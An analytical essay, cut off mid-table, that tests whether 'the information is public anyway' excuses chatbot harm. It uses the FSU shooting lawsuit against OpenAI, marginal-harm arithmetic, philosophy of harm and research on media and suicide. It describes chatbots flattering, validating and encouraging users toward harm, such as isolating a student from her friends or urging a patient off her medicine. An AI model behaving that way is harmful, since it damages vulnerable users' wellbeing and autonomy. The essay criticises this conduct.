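# When "It Is Freely Available Anyway" Fails as a Defense: AI Harms from Encouragement, Companionship and Persuasion

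## The defense and what it assumes

The availability defense is the argument that a chatbot does little or no harm by giving out information, because the person who asked could have got it elsewhere. Companies make this argument when someone has used a chatbot before hurting themselves or other people. People who write rules for chatbots also use it when deciding which questions a model should answer. The argument applies only to information, but in a long conversation a chatbot may also agree with the user, keep them company or urge them on.

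OpenAI used this defense for ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT advised the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025. On April 21, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions", that the information "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (*Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May, the widow of one of the men killed sued, and another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, sent the Associated Press the same sentence, which *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) gives in full.

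### Two claims in one sentence

OpenAI's sentence contains two claims: that everything ChatGPT told the man was already public, and that ChatGPT did not push him toward anything. Either could be true without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A chatbot could repeat only encyclopedia entries and still encourage a user, or it could reveal a secret in neutral prose.

An investigator can check the claim about facts by looking for each answer with a search engine, without reading the rest of the conversation, but someone has to read the conversation to check the claim about conduct. In this case, the accused man and ChatGPT exchanged more than 13,000 messages over more than a year, some about personal struggles and relationships, according to News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect's ChatGPT messages* (2026).

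It is a little odd that OpenAI made the second claim, because it would not need to mention encouragement if the public availability of the facts were enough to clear the chatbot. The press office may only have been thorough, but OpenAI also separates the two matters in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the headings of the February 2025 version. Hazardous information falls under restricted content, while encouraging illicit behavior and encouraging self-harm each have their own heading.

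The widow's lawyers can accept the claim about facts and still have a case to argue, since part of their allegation concerns conduct. They allege that the conversations "felt supportive" to the accused man and emboldened him, Orlando Weekly reported. Fox 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* cautioned that it remains unclear how far the chatbot's answers influenced him, if at all. Still, a conversation can feel supportive to someone with violent plans even if no line in it promotes violence, which OpenAI's sentence does not address. Both of OpenAI's claims could therefore be true even if the conversation made things worse.

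### The librarian and the friend

Suppose a reader asks a librarian for a book on picking locks. The book is on the open shelves, and a shop across the road sells it. The librarian hands it over, and a month later the reader burgles a neighbor. Did the librarian do any harm?

Most people would want to know what would have happened otherwise. That other course of events is the counterfactual. For a chatbot, the counterfactual is what would have happened if the person had not used it, or if it had answered differently. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so anyone who argues from one has to pick a particular alternative to compare with: the shop across the road, a web search, a friend, or nothing. The alternative they pick is the baseline. Marginal harm is the difference between the two:

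marginal harm = harm with the chatbot − harm under the baseline

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 readers borrow the book and 5 of them go on to commit a burglary. If the library had refused to lend it, all 1,000 would have crossed the road and bought a copy, and the same 5 would have committed their burglaries. The marginal harm of lending the book is 5 − 5 = 0, even though a library book played a part in five burglaries. If one of the five would have dropped the idea instead of crossing the road, the marginal harm is 5 − 4 = 1. The availability defense is the claim that the marginal harm is zero or close to it.

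Now suppose each of the 1,000 readers has a friend who knows nothing about locks, but tells him that he has the nerve for burglary and that the neighbors deserve it, and 12 readers commit one. The right baseline for the friend is a reader who has the book but no such friend, so the friend's marginal harm is 12 − 5 = 7 burglaries. The shop across the road doesn't reduce that number, because it sells only the book.

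A chatbot can supply information and encourage the user in the same conversation. The availability defense covers the information. Extending it to the encouragement assumes that any resulting harm comes from the facts. One could also argue that the person would have found just as much encouragement elsewhere. That might be true of some people, given what certain online forums are like, but it is a different argument and needs its own evidence. Finding a fact through a search engine doesn't show that this person had someone else ready to agree with them at the time.

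The widow's *Complaint* (Joshi, 2026) draws much the same line to argue that OpenAI has no legal immunity. It contrasts a product that holds "direct and active communications with users" with "a passive repository for information".

The strength of the defense depends heavily on the baseline, which people often choose without saying so. OpenAI compared ChatGPT with public sources on the internet. James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general, compared it with a human being, saying that prosecutors would be bringing a murder charge "if it was a person on the other end of that screen." OpenAI's comparison concerns what the accused man could have learned anyway, whereas Uthmeier's concerns blame, and people can deserve blame for helping with a crime that would have happened without them.

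### Why the defense is often right

The defense seems correct for many requests. If a chatbot refuses to give a fact that is one search away, it delays the rare person with bad intentions by a minute and denies an answer to everyone else who asked. OpenAI made a related point about the Florida case, calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter*.

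*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and judgment Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe choice. A refusal can leave the person asking without useful information, keep them from reaching an important resource or stop them from finishing legitimate work. It can also hurt Anthropic's reputation and weaken the broader case that a model can be both safe and helpful. The document gives the example of a question about the tactics that predators commonly use on children. The person asking might be a predator or a worried parent. A refusal leaves the parent without the warning signs, while the predator quite possibly knows the tactics already.

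Refusal can also send people somewhere worse, such as a website that gives the same fact with no warning, or with active encouragement. How often this happens is an empirical question, but when the alternative is bad, answering looks better by comparison. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes harmful instructions as especially challenging for a similar reason, since they set "empowering the user" directly against "preventing harm".

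Neither company treats availability as decisive. Anthropic's constitution lists counterfactual impact as one of eight considerations that bear on how much weight a possible harm deserves, and gives freely available information as the example. The list also includes the severity of the harm and the vulnerability of the people involved. Anthropic also holds that doing harm directly is generally worse than making it easier for someone else. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house. That seems right, and the same reasoning supports the librarian. But the comparison does not cover a locksmith who teaches the class and then spends the evening urging one student to break in.

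Companies use the defense after something has gone wrong, to answer the charge that their product contributed. People who write rules for model behavior use it in advance, as one reason to let a model answer. It also matters to analysts of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They ask whether releasing such a model adds any danger beyond what search engines and existing models already provide. They usually worry that someone will learn how to build a weapon or attack a computer network. In those cases technical knowledge probably accounts for much of the danger, so what was already available is a sensible first question. It's much less clear that the same question suits a chatbot that someone talks to every night about their marriage.

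### Informational, relational and persuasive harm

Informational harm comes from a person learning a fact. A man whose former partner has moved away to escape him asks a chatbot how to find someone's new address from public records, follows the steps and turns up at her door. The availability defense is meant for cases like this. If he would have found the same steps through a search engine that afternoon, the chatbot made little difference.

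Relational harm comes from how a chatbot relates to a person, such as by encouraging, validating or isolating them. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that her friends have been cold to her. The chatbot agrees that they don't deserve her, and keeps agreeing over the next two nights, until she stops answering their messages. The availability defense doesn't apply here, because the chatbot gave her no facts that she could have looked up elsewhere.

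Persuasive harm comes from the way a case is presented, which changes what someone believes or decides. Suppose a patient who is unsure about a treatment asks a chatbot for advice. It lists the side effects in detail and mentions only in passing that the treatment doubles the chance of survival, and the patient turns the treatment down. Every statement in the answer is true and appears in the hospital's own leaflet. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution forbid Claude to create a false impression through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis".

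These categories overlap. Encouragement can work as persuasion, and a friendly chatbot may persuade people more easily because they trust it. Persuasion can also rely on information. If a chatbot changes someone's mind by producing twenty accurate facts in five minutes, it's hard to say whether the person was persuaded by the facts themselves or by the way the chatbot chose and delivered them. The categories describe how harm comes about, and the same injury can come about in any of the three ways. Company frameworks tend to sort harms by what gets damaged instead. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, for instance, has separate headings for physical, psychological, economic and societal effects and for effects on individual autonomy. This helps assessors remember to consider mental health, but they can't use it to determine whether the availability of the facts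 is relevant to a given case.

### Holding the facts fixed

An ideal test of whether the defense covers a case would give two groups of people identical information, one from a neutral source and the other from a chatbot that encouraged them, kept them company or argued for a conclusion. The defense would hold if both groups suffered the same amount of harm, but it would not cover any extra harm in the second group, which would come from the manner of delivery rather than the information.

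No ethical researcher would run that experiment on people in crisis with serious harm as the outcome, so the available evidence is indirect. The oldest evidence comes from research on suicide and the media, where news of a death may be public everywhere while the prominence and tone of the coverage vary widely. In persuasion experiments, researchers can vary the facts, the framing and how well a message fits its reader, but they usually measure opinions, not injuries. Companionship experiments are closer to ordinary chatbot use, but the outcomes they measure, such as loneliness, are important without being catastrophic.

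Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote to a real person in trouble, but they have no comparison group. Court cases make some of these logs public, usually because a lawyer has chosen them to make a point, and courts decide who is responsible rather than estimate how much difference the chatbot made. Harm-assessment frameworks contain little evidence of harm, but they show how much weight companies and governments give to availability and whether they consider anything else.

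The results could well favor the defense in some cases. If chatbots persuade people mostly by supplying facts, then the facts matter more than critics of the defense tend to assume. And a lonely person at night often has nobody to talk to, so even a mediocre chatbot might leave some people better off than they would be without it.

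## The logic of the argument and the points where it can fail

Written out in steps, the availability defense goes like this:

1. The fact that the chatbot gave is public.
2. This person would have obtained it anyway.
3. Any harm that followed came from the fact.
4. So the marginal harm is close to zero.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the person would have had the same fact anyway, and only the fact did any damage, then the damage would have been the same without the chatbot. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that a premise is false.

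The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 without premise 1. That the fact is public matters only as a reason to believe that this particular person would have found it. In its statement about the Florida shooting, OpenAI asserts premise 1 but leaves the reader to supply premise 2, which is much harder to check.

### Where each premise can break

The claim that the information is public fails if the chatbot put together something no page contains. Suppose a patient wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine against her doctor's advice. Many websites have general information about coming off the drug, but probably none has a schedule that accounts for her weight, her two other prescriptions and her need to be fit for work on Monday. The claim also fails if the chatbot made something up. For example, it might tell her that people with her condition can stop overnight without trouble, when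 a search might well have shown her that this is false.

Premise 2 is about one person at one time, and a fact can be public without her ever learning it. She might not have searched, or might have given up after two confusing pages. She might have found the answer a week later, when she no longer wanted to stop, or on a page that opened with a warning. Still, for most questions people ask a chatbot, premise 2 is probably true of most of the people asking.

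Premise 3 fails if something other than the fact caused the harm. The patient may have known how to stop for months before a companion told her that she understands her own body better than any doctor does. Premises 1 and 2 could then be true and the conclusion still false.

Persuasion by a list of twenty true facts that all favor one side is harder to classify. If the facts caused the harm, premise 3 holds, but premise 2 then has to cover all twenty. She might have come across two or three of them on her own, along with some facts on the other side.

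### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how much each premise matters. All the numbers here are invented. Ten thousand people are thinking about stopping a prescribed medicine against advice. Three quantities describe what happens to them:

- a = 0.9 is the share who would learn how to stop without the chatbot.
- p0 = 0.01 is the share of those who know how that goes ahead under the baseline, which here is a plain web page.
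- p1 = 0.02 is the share that goes ahead after talking to a chatbot that tells everyone how to stop and also encourages them.

Under the baseline, 9,000 people know how to stop and 1 percent of them do it, which makes 90. With the chatbot, all 10,000 know and 2 percent do it, which makes 200. If each person who stops counts as one unit of harm (a simplification, because some of them will be fine), the marginal harm per person is:

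p1 − a·p0 = 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.011

That comes to 110 people. The same expression splits into two parts:

p1 − a·p0 = (1 − a)·p0 + (p1 − p0)

The part (1 − a)·p0 is the effect of the fact. A chatbot that told everyone how to stop, in the tone of an encyclopedia, would raise the number from 90 to 100, so the fact accounts for 10 people. The part p1 − p0 is the effect of the encouragement, which accounts for another 100. If a company defended this chatbot by pointing to the web page, its defense would be correct but would cover only the first 10 people.

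The split is slightly arbitrary. If the chatbot had encouraged people without explaining anything, 180 would have stopped, 90 more than under the baseline. So encouragement alone accounts for 90 people, the fact alone for 10, and another 10 stop only because they got both. The formula counts those 10 under encouragement. Counting them under the fact instead would give 20 for the fact and 90 for encouragement, which would still account for most of the effect.

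The formula also assumes that people who would have found the fact anyway are no more determined than the rest. They are probably more determined, since they would have bothered to look. In that case the fact would account for fewer than 10 people, which helps the defense.

Stopping a medicine takes both knowing how and deciding to do it. When an act needs both, widespread knowledge makes encouragement matter more. Suppose a chatbot encourages people but explains nothing, and again doubles the rate from 1 to 2 percent. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 people know how to stop, the encouragement produces 10 extra cases. If 9,000 know, it produces 90, and if everybody knows, 100. If "everyone knew this already," a company can therefore do less harm by stating the fact, but more people are in a position to act on encouragement. Many serious decisions, such as leaving a job or cutting off a sister,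 need no special knowledge, so for them a is 1 from the start.

The formula also shows why the defense suits the weapons cases in which analysts usually discuss it. If people have already made up their minds and lack only the technical knowledge, then p0 and p1 are both 1, encouragement adds nothing, and the marginal harm is 1 − a, which depends only on how many of them would have found the knowledge elsewhere.

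### What the chatbot replaces

So far the baseline has been a web page with no opinion about what anyone should do. Other baselines give very different answers, even with the same 10,000 people:

| Comparison | Stop under the baseline | Stop with the chatbot | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging chatbot against a plain web page | 90 | 200 | 110 |
| Encouraging chatbot against an equally encouraging forum (p0 = 0.02) | 180 | 200 | 20 |
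| Encouraging chatbot against a protective friend (p0 = 0.005) | 45 | 200 | 155 |
| Supportive chatbot (p1 = 0.005) against a plain web page | 90 | 50 | −40 |

The chatbot behaves the same way in the first three rows. In the last row, it talks some people out of stopping, and 40 fewer people stop than would have if they had only read the web page.

The persuasion researcher Ben Tappin makes this point about chatbot research as a whole in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026). He argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what it is compared with, and that a different comparison can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. Medical researchers similarly test a new drug against the standard treatment, because that's what patients would otherwise get, and a drug that beats a placebo may still do worse than the standard treatment. In experiments on loneliness,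 public knowledge and political persuasion, Tappin finds that the chatbot's effect tends to shrink, and sometimes disappears, when the alternative changes from nothing to a conversation with a stranger, a web search or a video ad.

For example, researchers who found chatbots more sycophantic than people were comparing them with anonymous strangers on the internet and advice columnists. Most people who want to talk about a quarrel go to a spouse or friend, and Tappin suspects that they may be flattered there too, possibly more than by chatbots.

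This must be right as far as it goes, so critics of the availability defense can't simply ignore counterfactuals. Showing that a chatbot encouraged a user doesn't by itself show that the user ended up worse off. But the argument does little to defend a company that compares its chatbot with a search engine. A web search is a reasonable baseline when a chatbot supplies a fact, but a strange one for a year of nightly conversation, because few people who lost their chatbot would spend those evenings reading search results.

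Tappin thinks no baseline is intrinsically more correct than another, since different baselines answer different questions. But learning what chatbots do to society requires comparing them with "whatever people would have been doing otherwise", and there is little evidence about what that is. In Tappin's reading, the European Union's ban on manipulative AI has a similar gap because it depends on what people would otherwise have decided but never specifies the baseline. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. None of these is easy, since records of online activity miss whatever people do offline, and people report their own habits unreliably.

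A company deciding how its chatbot should behave is instead choosing between versions of one product. In the example, 200 people stop their medicine after talking to the encouraging version, 100 after a neutral version that gives the same facts, and 50 after the supportive version. Releasing the encouraging version instead of the supportive one therefore leads 150 more people to stop. Neither a nor p0 appears in that calculation, so what was already on the web doesn't matter, provided the same people use the chatbot either way. If the supportive version annoyed users so much that they left for the encouraging forum, the company would again have to consider what is available elsewhere.

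Averages can also hide harm to individuals. The supportive chatbot might reduce the number of people who stop from 90 to 50 by persuading 60 people not to stop and leading 20 others to do so. A health ministry would be pleased with the lower total, but those 20 people would still be worse off because of the chatbot, and telling their families that it helped someone else would be no answer.

### Competition between sources

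In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang (2024) makes a broader case for relying on the alternatives. Zhang argues that competition between information sources can keep many of the risks of chatbot output from turning into real harm, so governments often don't need to regulate the output directly.

Chatbots compete with each other, and a user who gets a bad answer from one can easily switch to another, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve. Chatbots also compete with search engines, newspapers, television and books, and people can use one source to check another. As evidence that people do check, Zhang cites research showing that most people relied on trustworthy outlets during the Covid-19 pandemic. Other research cited in the article found that readers were quicker to judge a headline inaccurate if AI had written it,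 whether or not it was true. Zhang thinks it is enough for some users to be careful, because companies will want to keep them.

Zhang concedes that markets handle privacy and copyright badly, that some users are uncritical, and that some are short-sighted and overlook slow, indirect damage. For uncritical users, Zhang recommends transparency rules and education about AI.

This argument is decent for errors of fact. If a chatbot gets a drug interaction wrong, the leaflet in the box can correct it. It's less clear what would correct a chatbot that keeps telling a user they're right. Zhang's mechanism depends on users noticing when the output gets worse and leaving. Someone who likes being agreed with may take agreement as a sign of quality, in which case competition rewards the company whose chatbot agrees most. The article is about hate speech, bias, misinformation and similar harms, though,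 and Zhang doesn't claim to have solved the problems of companionship.

Relying on a critical minority has another difficulty. Fussy customers at a bakery protect the other customers because everyone gets the same bread. But a chatbot adapts to each user, so it might give fussy users the candor they want and other people agreement, and the company would receive no complaints.

### "Another chatbot would have said it"

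Because many chatbots are available, someone could also extend the availability defense from facts to encouragement, arguing that if this chatbot hadn't told the patient to trust herself, another would have. This is another form of the forum row in the table, and it may be true for some users.

People have long made the same argument about jobs and weapons, and it is often factually wrong. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, used to tell readers that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations doesn't save 100 lives, because someone else would have done most of them. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (Todd, 2015) explains why the organization came to give this argument less weight: when someone turns down a skilled job, it often stays empty. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* (Kuhn) adds that many firms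 hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of places, so taking a job there doesn't push anybody else out.

Politicians use the argument to defend selling arms to oppressive governments, which they say would otherwise buy the weapons elsewhere. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*. Christensen's longer article, *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), replies that such sales often leave the victims worse off than they would have been otherwise.

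Encouragement seems to resemble Kuhn's firms more than a single vacancy, because there is no fixed quantity of it that somebody has to deliver. For another chatbot to replace the first, the patient would have to open it that night and tell it the same story, and it would have to answer in the same way. It would also have to influence her as much, perhaps without the months of conversation that led her to trust the first one. Sometimes all of that will be true, but a company that relies on it should have some evidence.

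Suppose, though, that the company does have the evidence, and another chatbot would have said the same thing. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described a similar case in *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

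Measured by marginal harm, George ought to take the job, since the research will go more slowly with him than with his rival. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, implies the same. Williams thought this was wrong because it leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for the actions of others. If only outcomes matter, there is no basic difference between what other people do because I encouraged them and what they do because I gave them a chance. This distinction is close to the one between the friend who urges someone to burgle a neighbor and the librarian who lends the book.

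Williams didn't think this settled every case. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to let nineteen go if a visitor named Jim shoots one himself. Williams conceded that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. So what would happen otherwise can sometimes outweigh a strong objection to doing the thing oneself. Much of the argument about George also depends on his integrity, in the sense that nobody should expect him to set aside convictions on which he has built his life. A company can hardly ask for the same consideration, but it still seems responsible for what its own product tells people in a way that it isn't responsible for what a rival's product tells them.

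### Preemption

Williams asks what George should do. Whether an act harms anyone when somebody else would have done the same is a separate question, and the usual definition of harm has trouble with it. That definition, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, says that someone suffers harm when things go worse for her than they otherwise would have. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, considers this intuitively plausible and defends it against five objections. Marginal harm applies the same idea to a population.

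Suppose a woman tells chatbot A that she is thinking of stopping her medicine. A tells her to trust herself, she stops, and a week later she is in the hospital. If A had urged her to call her doctor, she would have closed A and opened chatbot B, which would have told her to trust herself, and she would have stopped anyway. On the counterfactual account, A didn't harm her, because she would have been no better off without its reply. B didn't harm her either, since she never opened it, yet she is in the hospital because a chatbot talked her into stopping her medicine.

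Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. It also creates a practical problem, because the marginal harms of separate products no longer add up to their combined harm. Suppose the 10,000 people in the earlier example are split equally between two encouraging chatbots, A and B, which behave alike, and anyone who lost one would use the other. A's marginal harm is zero, because its 5,000 users would get the same encouragement from B, and B's is zero for the same reason. But if neither chatbot existed and people had only the web page to read, 90 would stop instead of 200. Each company can therefore truthfully report zero marginal harm, even though the two chatbots together lead 110 more people to stop. To measure that combined harm, a regulator would have to use a baseline in which neither chatbot encourages anyone.

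Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve the preemption problem. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman reports that it has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the counterfactual account, and maybe even the notion of harm. Immerman instead defends a modified version of the account. In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes that only some of the alternatives to an act are relevant when judging whether it harmed anyone. On that view, the dispute about the woman in the hospital would be about whether to include B's reply in the comparison.

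*What it means for an event to harm* defends another approach, which asks whether an event caused someone to be worse off than she was before. On that view A did harm the woman, because she was managing before its reply and wasn't afterward. But many people turn to a chatbot when their lives are already getting worse. To separate the chatbot's effect from a decline that was coming anyway, an investigator would probably still have to ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened without the chatbot.

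In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and Thompson give a more formal reason to keep counterfactuals. They use causal models, which represent how one event brings about another, to show that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will miss some harmful actions. So preemption seems to be a reason to choose the baseline more carefully rather than drop it.

### Small differences and changing baselines

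The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the weapons chemist's excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. According to *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover's main point is that people confuse making no difference with making a very small one.

In Glover's example, a hundred villagers each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit could say that he had harmed nobody, even though together they have taken all the food. Glover concludes that each bandit is answerable for his share of the damage, which is one lunch, and calls this the Principle of Divisibility. The same reasoning applies to someone who gets a little encouragement from a chatbot, a forum and a podcast, if none of them alone would have had a noticeable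 effect. It doesn't settle the case of the woman in the hospital, because A's reply was enough by itself and so was B's.

Glover also warns about what he calls size illusions. A donation that makes no noticeable difference to a famine may still save someone's life. A low rate of harm can likewise look like nothing. If a chatbot has 100 million users and its encouraging style tips one in a million into a bad decision, that is 100 people. The notes from Pomona College record a fair objection to Glover, which is that everyone in Los Angeles contributes a little to the smog, so contributing to it doesn't show that a particular driver did anything wrong. A company with 100 million users differs from one driver because its own contribution can affect many people.

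Glover's paper also covers spirals, in which an act that seems to change nothing helps to start a trend. For example, a party that loses a few voters looks less worth voting for, so it loses more. Tappin mentions a similar possibility for chatbots. Once nearly everybody uses one, the friend a lonely person would have called may be busy with a chatbot of their own. The baseline then no longer includes the protective friend. In the worked example, replacing that friend with the encouraging forum cuts the measured marginal harm from 155 people to 20, even though nothing else has changed.

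### Size and responsibility

Preemption is puzzling partly because the word "harm" covers two questions. One is how much worse things went because of the chatbot, which depends on the baseline. The other is who is responsible for what happened. George's case shows that someone can be responsible for work that would have gone ahead without him.

A product can also make the difference to whether harm happens without its maker being to blame. Suppose a man uses a railway timetable to get to the town where his former partner is hiding, and would have given up without it. Nobody would blame the railway. Responsibility depends on other things, such as what the company knew or could have foreseen, whether its product urged the person on, and how freely the person chose. The last of these often favors the company, because a patient who stops taking her medicine after a chatbot talks to her about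 it still makes that decision herself.

A legislator deciding whether to restrict companion chatbots mainly needs to know their net effect compared with what people would otherwise have. If they do more good than harm by that comparison, a ban would make things worse, however badly some of the companies have behaved. A family in court is asking who is responsible, but may also need an estimate of the effect, because they usually have to show that the conduct made a difference. A company that replies that the facts were on the internet has addressed only part of the question of how large that difference was. Its critics are also mistaken if they conclude that the person would otherwise have been safe because the chatbot behaved badly.

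## Suicide after media coverage: population studies and trials

Suicides have risen in many countries after heavy coverage of a famous person's suicide, and they may fall after stories about people who came through a crisis. Nearly every adult already knows that suicide exists, so these reports tell readers little about what a person in despair could do. If public knowledge made a message harmless, the reports would hardly affect how many people die. Researchers have studied for fifty years whether a story can do harm without revealing a secret, which is close to the question the availability defense raises. However, their research covers newspapers, television, film and music, which don't involve a two-way conversation, and it separates the effects of facts and framing less cleanly than it first appears to.

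### From Werther to Papageno

Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide, started a debate over whether readers across Europe were imitating him. In 1897 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people are open to suggestion, but he thought imitation was too rare to affect a country's suicide rate and saw no use in banning newspaper stories about suicide. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides rose after *The New York Times* ran stories about a suicide, and he called this the Werther effect.

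Domaradzki (2021) recounts this history in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* and tallies the results of 98 original studies that followed. Of these, 69 reported more suicides or suicidal behavior after news coverage or fiction, 16 found no effect and 9 had mixed results. The other 4 found fewer suicides, either when a strike kept newspapers from printing suicide stories or after journalists adopted new guidelines.

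In 2010, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues named the idea that a story might prevent suicides, in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They collected 497 articles about suicide that Austria's largest newspapers had published in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate two weeks earlier, in regions where more than a tenth of people read the newspaper. They then used statistics to sort the articles into four groups by content.

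One group consisted mostly of articles about people who had thought about suicide and found another way to cope. It was the only group of articles followed by a fall, on average, in the suicide rate. The researchers called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys remind him of other options.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found that suicides rose after articles built around statistics and after articles that quoted experts, corrected myths and gave helpline numbers. They point out that reporters often mixed this material with talk of an epidemic or of worsening social problems. Editors may also commission such articles when deaths already seem to be rising. Ordinary reports of a death, by far the largest group of articles, were not significantly associated with suicides. All the correlations were small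 and came from six months in one country.

Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, the lead author, also co-wrote the main meta-analysis, the Toronto study and both trials described below, so these results are less independent of each other than the number of papers suggests.

### After a celebrity's death

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is the best summary of the research on real deaths. It covers 31 usable studies that compared suicides before and after coverage, and its main estimates are based on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

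| What the media reported | Change in suicides (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 13% more suicides (8 to 18) | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, including the method | 30% more suicides by that method (18 to 44) | 11 |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | 0.2% more suicides (−0.3 to 0.8) | 5 |

The two celebrity estimates cover a median of 28 days after the coverage began. For scale, the researchers cite a 6 percent rise associated with the 2009 financial crisis, although that rise lasted longer. The rise after celebrity suicides was 17 percent in studies of entertainers and 8 percent in studies of other celebrities.

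The null result in the last row is important because most coverage of suicide isn't about celebrities. But it's weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The estimate is for a single extra article, and the researchers usually counted deaths over only the next day or week. Ten articles that each had the effect at the top of the interval would together add about 8 percent. The five studies also combined recovery stories with reports of deaths, so a harmful effect and a protective one could have canceled each other out.

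The 13 percent figure may be too high. The individual studies disagreed widely, and the pattern of their results suggests that some researchers who found no effect never published. The estimate fell to 10 percent when the team added the weaker studies, and also when they kept only one of the three studies about the actor Robin Williams.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. After Williams died in August 2014, suicides rose by about 10 percent in the United States, Canada and Australia. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) projected from earlier trends that 1,949 people would die by suicide in those two countries over the next five months. The actual number was 2,051, which is 5 percent higher but within the range that chance could produce. British audiences may have felt less attached to Williams, or middle-aged men in Britain may have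 had better access to help. Pitman and colleagues couldn't say whether British newspapers had covered the death more carefully, because nobody had studied that coverage.

Most of this research uses weekly or monthly figures, which make it hard to rule out other events as causes. Ha and Yang (2021) used daily figures in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*. Their data covered every recorded suicide in South Korea from 2005 to 2018, about 37 a day, along with 13 celebrity suicides that received heavy coverage. They adjusted for the season, the weather, the stock market, unemployment and divorce rates.

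Suicides were not unusually high or low in the ten days before a celebrity's death. One day after it, they were 16.4 percent above the expected number, though this estimate is uncertain (significant only at the 10 percent level). The average increase over ten days was 19.3 percent, which is a much more certain estimate and amounts to roughly 70 additional deaths per celebrity. Women and people under 30 accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase.

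Ha and Yang also looked at ten celebrity deaths from illness or accident, and suicides didn't rise after those, so general grief over a famous person is probably not the explanation. Coverage also doesn't seem to merely hasten deaths that would have happened soon anyway. If it did, the daily count should later drop below normal, but the average over the 40 days after a celebrity suicide was still 14.1 percent above the expected number.

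### What readers learned

The 30 percent rise in deaths by a method after the media reported it seems to support the defense's premise that the facts cause the harm. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reply that total suicides rose too, so the effect must go beyond knowledge of the method. That doesn't quite follow, because the total also rises if more people die by one method and nobody switches to it from another.

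In the Korean data, nine of the 13 celebrities died by the same method. After those nine deaths, suicides by that method rose by an average of 42.9 percent over ten days, while suicides by other methods didn't rise significantly. Based on the daily averages, that is about 8 more deaths a day by that method, compared with about 7 more a day by all methods after all 13 celebrity deaths. Suicides by that method could therefore account for the whole increase.

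However, that method already accounted for about half of the country's suicides, so very few readers could have learned of it from the news. The reports more likely increased its cognitive availability, meaning how readily it came to mind. This counts against the availability defense, because media repetition of a fact that almost everyone knew still seems to have had an effect.

The coverage did give readers one new fact, that a particular person had died this way. Any one newspaper could say that its readers would have heard this anyway, much as each of two encouraging chatbots can point to the other, and for a famous person that would usually be true. But in Korea, suicides rose more after the deaths with at least 1,200 online articles than after those with fewer. The thousandth article adds very little information to the first hundred, so the repetition itself may cause some of the harm.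 This is uncertain because more articles also reach more people, and the best-known celebrities get the most articles.

### The Toronto study

In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effect of how journalists tell stories about suicide. They began with 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014 that had suicide as a major focus, from newspapers, magazines and news sites that people in Toronto read. For an earlier study, coders had recorded what each article contained, such as a celebrity's death, a method or a message of hope. Hawley and colleagues used those records to sort the articles into groups. They then fitted a statistical model of how the weekly number of suicides in Toronto changed from the week before each article through the four weeks after it.

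| Group | Rule for inclusion | Articles | Suicides over the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A celebrity's suicide, or anyone else's suicide with the method | 2,882 | Rose or leveled off |
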